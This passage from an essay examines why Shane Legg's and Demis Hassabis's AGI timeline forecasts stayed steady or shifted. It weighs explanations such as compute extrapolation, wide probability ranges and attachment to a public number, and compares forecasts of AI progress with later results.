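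Defenders of this explanation can answer that the multiplication depends on requiring every ability, not on requiring genius. Minimal AGI has to match people at every typical task, so excellent mathematics can't make up for poor learning. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he would want to be sure a system "didn't have a gap". News of progress in one area should therefore move his date about as little as it moves Hassabis's, even though Legg's threshold is lower.

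This explanation is fair for the period since 2023, but Legg's date is much older than his rule against gaps. He was already forecasting 2028 when he still expected a human-level machine to have weak spots, so the rule can't have kept his date steady then. It may have helped him ignore impressive demonstrations later, but that only explains why good news didn't bring his date closer. He also needed enough good news about the weak abilities to keep the chance at 50% as 2028 approached.

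### What changed for Hassabis in 2026

Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved several years closer in 2026, although he describes AGI in the same way as before. The revision still fits the argument if the progress of 2026 improved the abilities that had been holding AGI back. In the example with three abilities, raising planning from 0.7 to 0.9 and learning from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the overall chance from 0.33 to 0.68.

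In January, Hassabis had already listed the abilities that were holding AGI back. The reply would be empty if he could choose them afterward. He told Kantrowitz that AI needed continual learning, better memory, a more efficient way of choosing what to keep in mind, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also said AI was far behind in invention and physical skill.

Some of these did improve. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible. He explained that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path, and "we can see agents really happening now". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, so better agents are evidence of better planning.

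The evidence on continual learning is much weaker. In January Hassabis said that nobody had found a way for a model to keep changing as it learns from use. In July Epoch AI saw little sign that models learned from earlier attempts at a board game. If continual learning was still missing in October, the forecast could have moved that far only if he had become confident that somebody would soon solve it.

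澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs, as another reason for the October forecast. In February the company reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how the most difficult drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Hassabis has said AI was already good at problems like this, which have a clear question and a measurable answer. If the result changed his date, then he was responding to progress in an area where AI was already strong, and his definition didn't keep the date steady. But the newspaper doesn't quote him making this connection, so it isn't strong evidence about his reasoning.

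Hassabis also had a reason to sound urgent. He told Axios that he chose some of his recent terms, such as "foothills of the singularity", partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing. He was explaining his vocabulary and didn't mention his dates, but someone who wants others to hurry has some incentive to mention the early end of a range.

### Other reasons for a date to stay the same

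At least six other explanations are possible. They overlap, and more than one may be true, but each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation from computing power | The date changes when trends in hardware and data change, whatever AGI means and whatever the latest model can do |
| A wide initial probability distribution | Early years can pass without AGI and the forecast needs little revision; the range narrows later |
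| A rolling window | The wording stays the same while the calendar date slips |
| Attachment to a public number | The number survives changes in the definition and in the reasons for it |
| A vague threshold | No result counts clearly for or against the forecast |
| A good forecast | The same person's other predictions come true roughly on time |

#### Computing power

Legg told Patel that his date went back to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 (his later blog post implies a year or two earlier). He became convinced that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. That would raise the value of algorithms that could use ever more of both, so people would look for them. Better algorithms would then make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He also calculated that in the 2020s it should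 become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then and eventually lead to AGI.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact definition of AGI. It also explains why Legg didn't need to react to each new system, since the forecast was on schedule as long as hardware and data kept growing.

His expectation about data was right, at least for text. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 0.9 billion words. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. (Someone could object that people also take in an enormous amount through their eyes.)

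Legg's hardware forecast for 2020 was nearly right. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he predicted that by then the fastest supercomputer would do about $10^{18}$ calculations a second on a standard benchmark. The record at the end of that year was 0.44 × $10^{18}$, and a machine passed $10^{18}$ in 2022. Growth then slowed, and the record at the end of 2025 was about 1.8 × $10^{18}$, far below the $10^{20}$ he expected before 2030. On this explanation alone, Legg should have moved his date later. He could justify keeping it, because AI training uses less precise arithmetic, at which computers have improved much faster.

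The explanation leaves out the time needed to find the right algorithms, which a graph of supercomputers can't show. In the same 2009 post, Legg concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was finding those algorithms. He guessed, based on his reading of neuroscience and machine learning, that within ten years researchers would have learning methods good enough to play the part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

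#### A wide distribution

In his 2011 interview, Legg gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. Because his range was so wide, he didn't have to explain why 2018 passed without AGI. But someone that unsure should also give more weight to new evidence, which makes the middle of the forecast easier to move.

For example, suppose a well-informed colleague expects AGI 20 years later than Legg does, and the colleague's own estimate has a standard deviation of 10 years. If both forecasts follow bell curves, Legg should move his date by

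$$20 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 10^2} \text{ years},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of his forecast. The range in the interview corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 12.5 years, so he should move by about 12 years. The narrower range in his 2009 post corresponds to about 5.5 years, so he should move by less than five. Confidence explains a steady date better than uncertainty does.

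Legg faced nearly this situation in the comments on that post. Carl Shulman told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with his estimates. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much in developing AGI. Two years later, Legg left his prediction unchanged.

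#### Rolling windows

程 writes that Hassabis's position was rock-steady for a long time, with AGI at least five to ten years away. He was still using the same wording with Kantrowitz in January 2026, but by then the window had moved to 2031–2036.

At the same Davos meeting, Hassabis stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which is before the range he gave Kantrowitz begins. He had added physical skills to his definition for Kantrowitz, and that may explain the difference. Otherwise, "five to ten years" looks more like a habitual phrase than a calculated range, and his repeating it is weak evidence that his belief has stayed the same. Legg named a year, so habitual phrasing doesn't explain his steady date.

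#### Attachment to a number

People often find it awkward to abandon a number they have published. Legg has kept his 2028 forecast even though he changed what he meant by human-level AI and the "proto-AGI" he had predicted arrived late. We would expect this if he was attached to the date.

We would also expect a steady date if he was simply confident in his reasoning about hardware. To tell which explanation is right, an interviewer could ask for forecasts he has never made in public, such as the year in which a model will learn an office job as well as a new employee. If those forecasts shifted with the evidence while 2028 stayed fixed, attachment would be the better explanation. His revision in November 2026 doesn't settle the question, because he raised the probability. That makes his old forecast look better, and a person attached to a number would find it much easier than lowering the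 probability.

Legg told Patel that somebody would surely say in 2029 that he had been wrong, but that he had only ever claimed a 50% chance. That is a reasonable defense of a probability, but it also makes the forecast easy to keep unchanged.

#### A vague threshold

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his old predictions, and counted two right, five partly right and three wrong from the previous year. He has a sensible rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but it doesn't help grade "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

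Legg admitted that his threshold in 2011 was vague, but he also named a warning sign. He thought human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and apply what it had learned in one game to another. DeepMind's program that learned 49 Atari games, published in 2015, met only part of this description because it learned each game separately. Someone who wanted a forecast that no new evidence could count against wouldn't have offered such a specific sign. Legg's later procedure, under which one confirmed failure disqualifies a system, is even more precise.

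Hassabis's threshold is more open to interpretation. He hasn't said what counts as a flaw or exactly how many inventions he would need to see. That vagueness could delay an announcement of AGI almost indefinitely, but it doesn't explain a steady date, because his date moved.

#### A good forecast

Legg's date may have stayed the same because events went roughly as he expected. His predictions about data and hardware came true on time or about two years late, and proto-AGI came more than two years late. He was right in 2009 that learned generative models would become powerful, though most of the methods he listed were not the ones that succeeded. This is a good record for such early forecasts, and he seems to have understood the main causes of progress but been a little optimistic about timing.

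Even if he forecast the causes correctly, the final step is still uncertain. His 50% estimate will also have to become 0% or 100% by the deadline, so even an excellent forecast can't stay steady until then.

### Whether steady forecasters were more accurate

Nobody can check a predicted AGI date yet, but people can check shorter-term forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He included his own predictions, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also used forecasts from surveys, AI companies and the LEAP panel, whose members include AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

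| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
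| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, as measured by METR, which evaluates AI models. The median forecast about open problems, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

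Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This correction is useful for short forecasts. Applying it to Hassabis's two to three years would give a range of two to nine years, but Todd doesn't claim that it works over such periods.

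He scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, not AGI dates, and he didn't score Legg or Hassabis. His results still matter for judging steady dates. If progress was faster than most people expected, most of them should have moved their dates closer. A forecaster who didn't must either have expected the faster progress or have failed to learn from it. Legg could say he expected it, because a 50% chance by 2028 required rapid progress.

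Hassabis has a harder time making that case. From March 2025 to January 2026 he kept to "five to ten years", longer than the three to five he had given just before, even though models improved faster than most forecasts during those months. In October 2026 he expected AGI at about the date his January 2025 forecast had implied. If his latest view is right, he was less accurate during the period when his wording was steadiest.

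Todd's own forecasts also became more accurate through revision. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year. His mistake also supports Legg's method, since extending the recent trend would have worked better than expecting a return to the older one.

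"Almost everyone" is too strong for forecasters, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median answers were mostly close. The respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But their forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bolder predictions that failed, including a claim that an agent called Manus would be able to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

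Todd's measures also favor the abilities at which AI is strongest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's reports on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that seems able to do a 33-hour task could do about one hour of real research work. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

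AI improved very quickly on benchmarks but much more slowly at messy everyday work, and AGI under either founder's definition has to wait for the slower part. A demanding definition should keep a forecast steady in these conditions, so most of the surprises in Todd's table should have had little effect on Hassabis's date. Yet it moved several years closer. He may have seen improvements inside Google that the public measures miss. He may also have treated success in mathematics and programming as a sign that the rest would follow, in which case his definition steadied his forecast much less than the argument requires.
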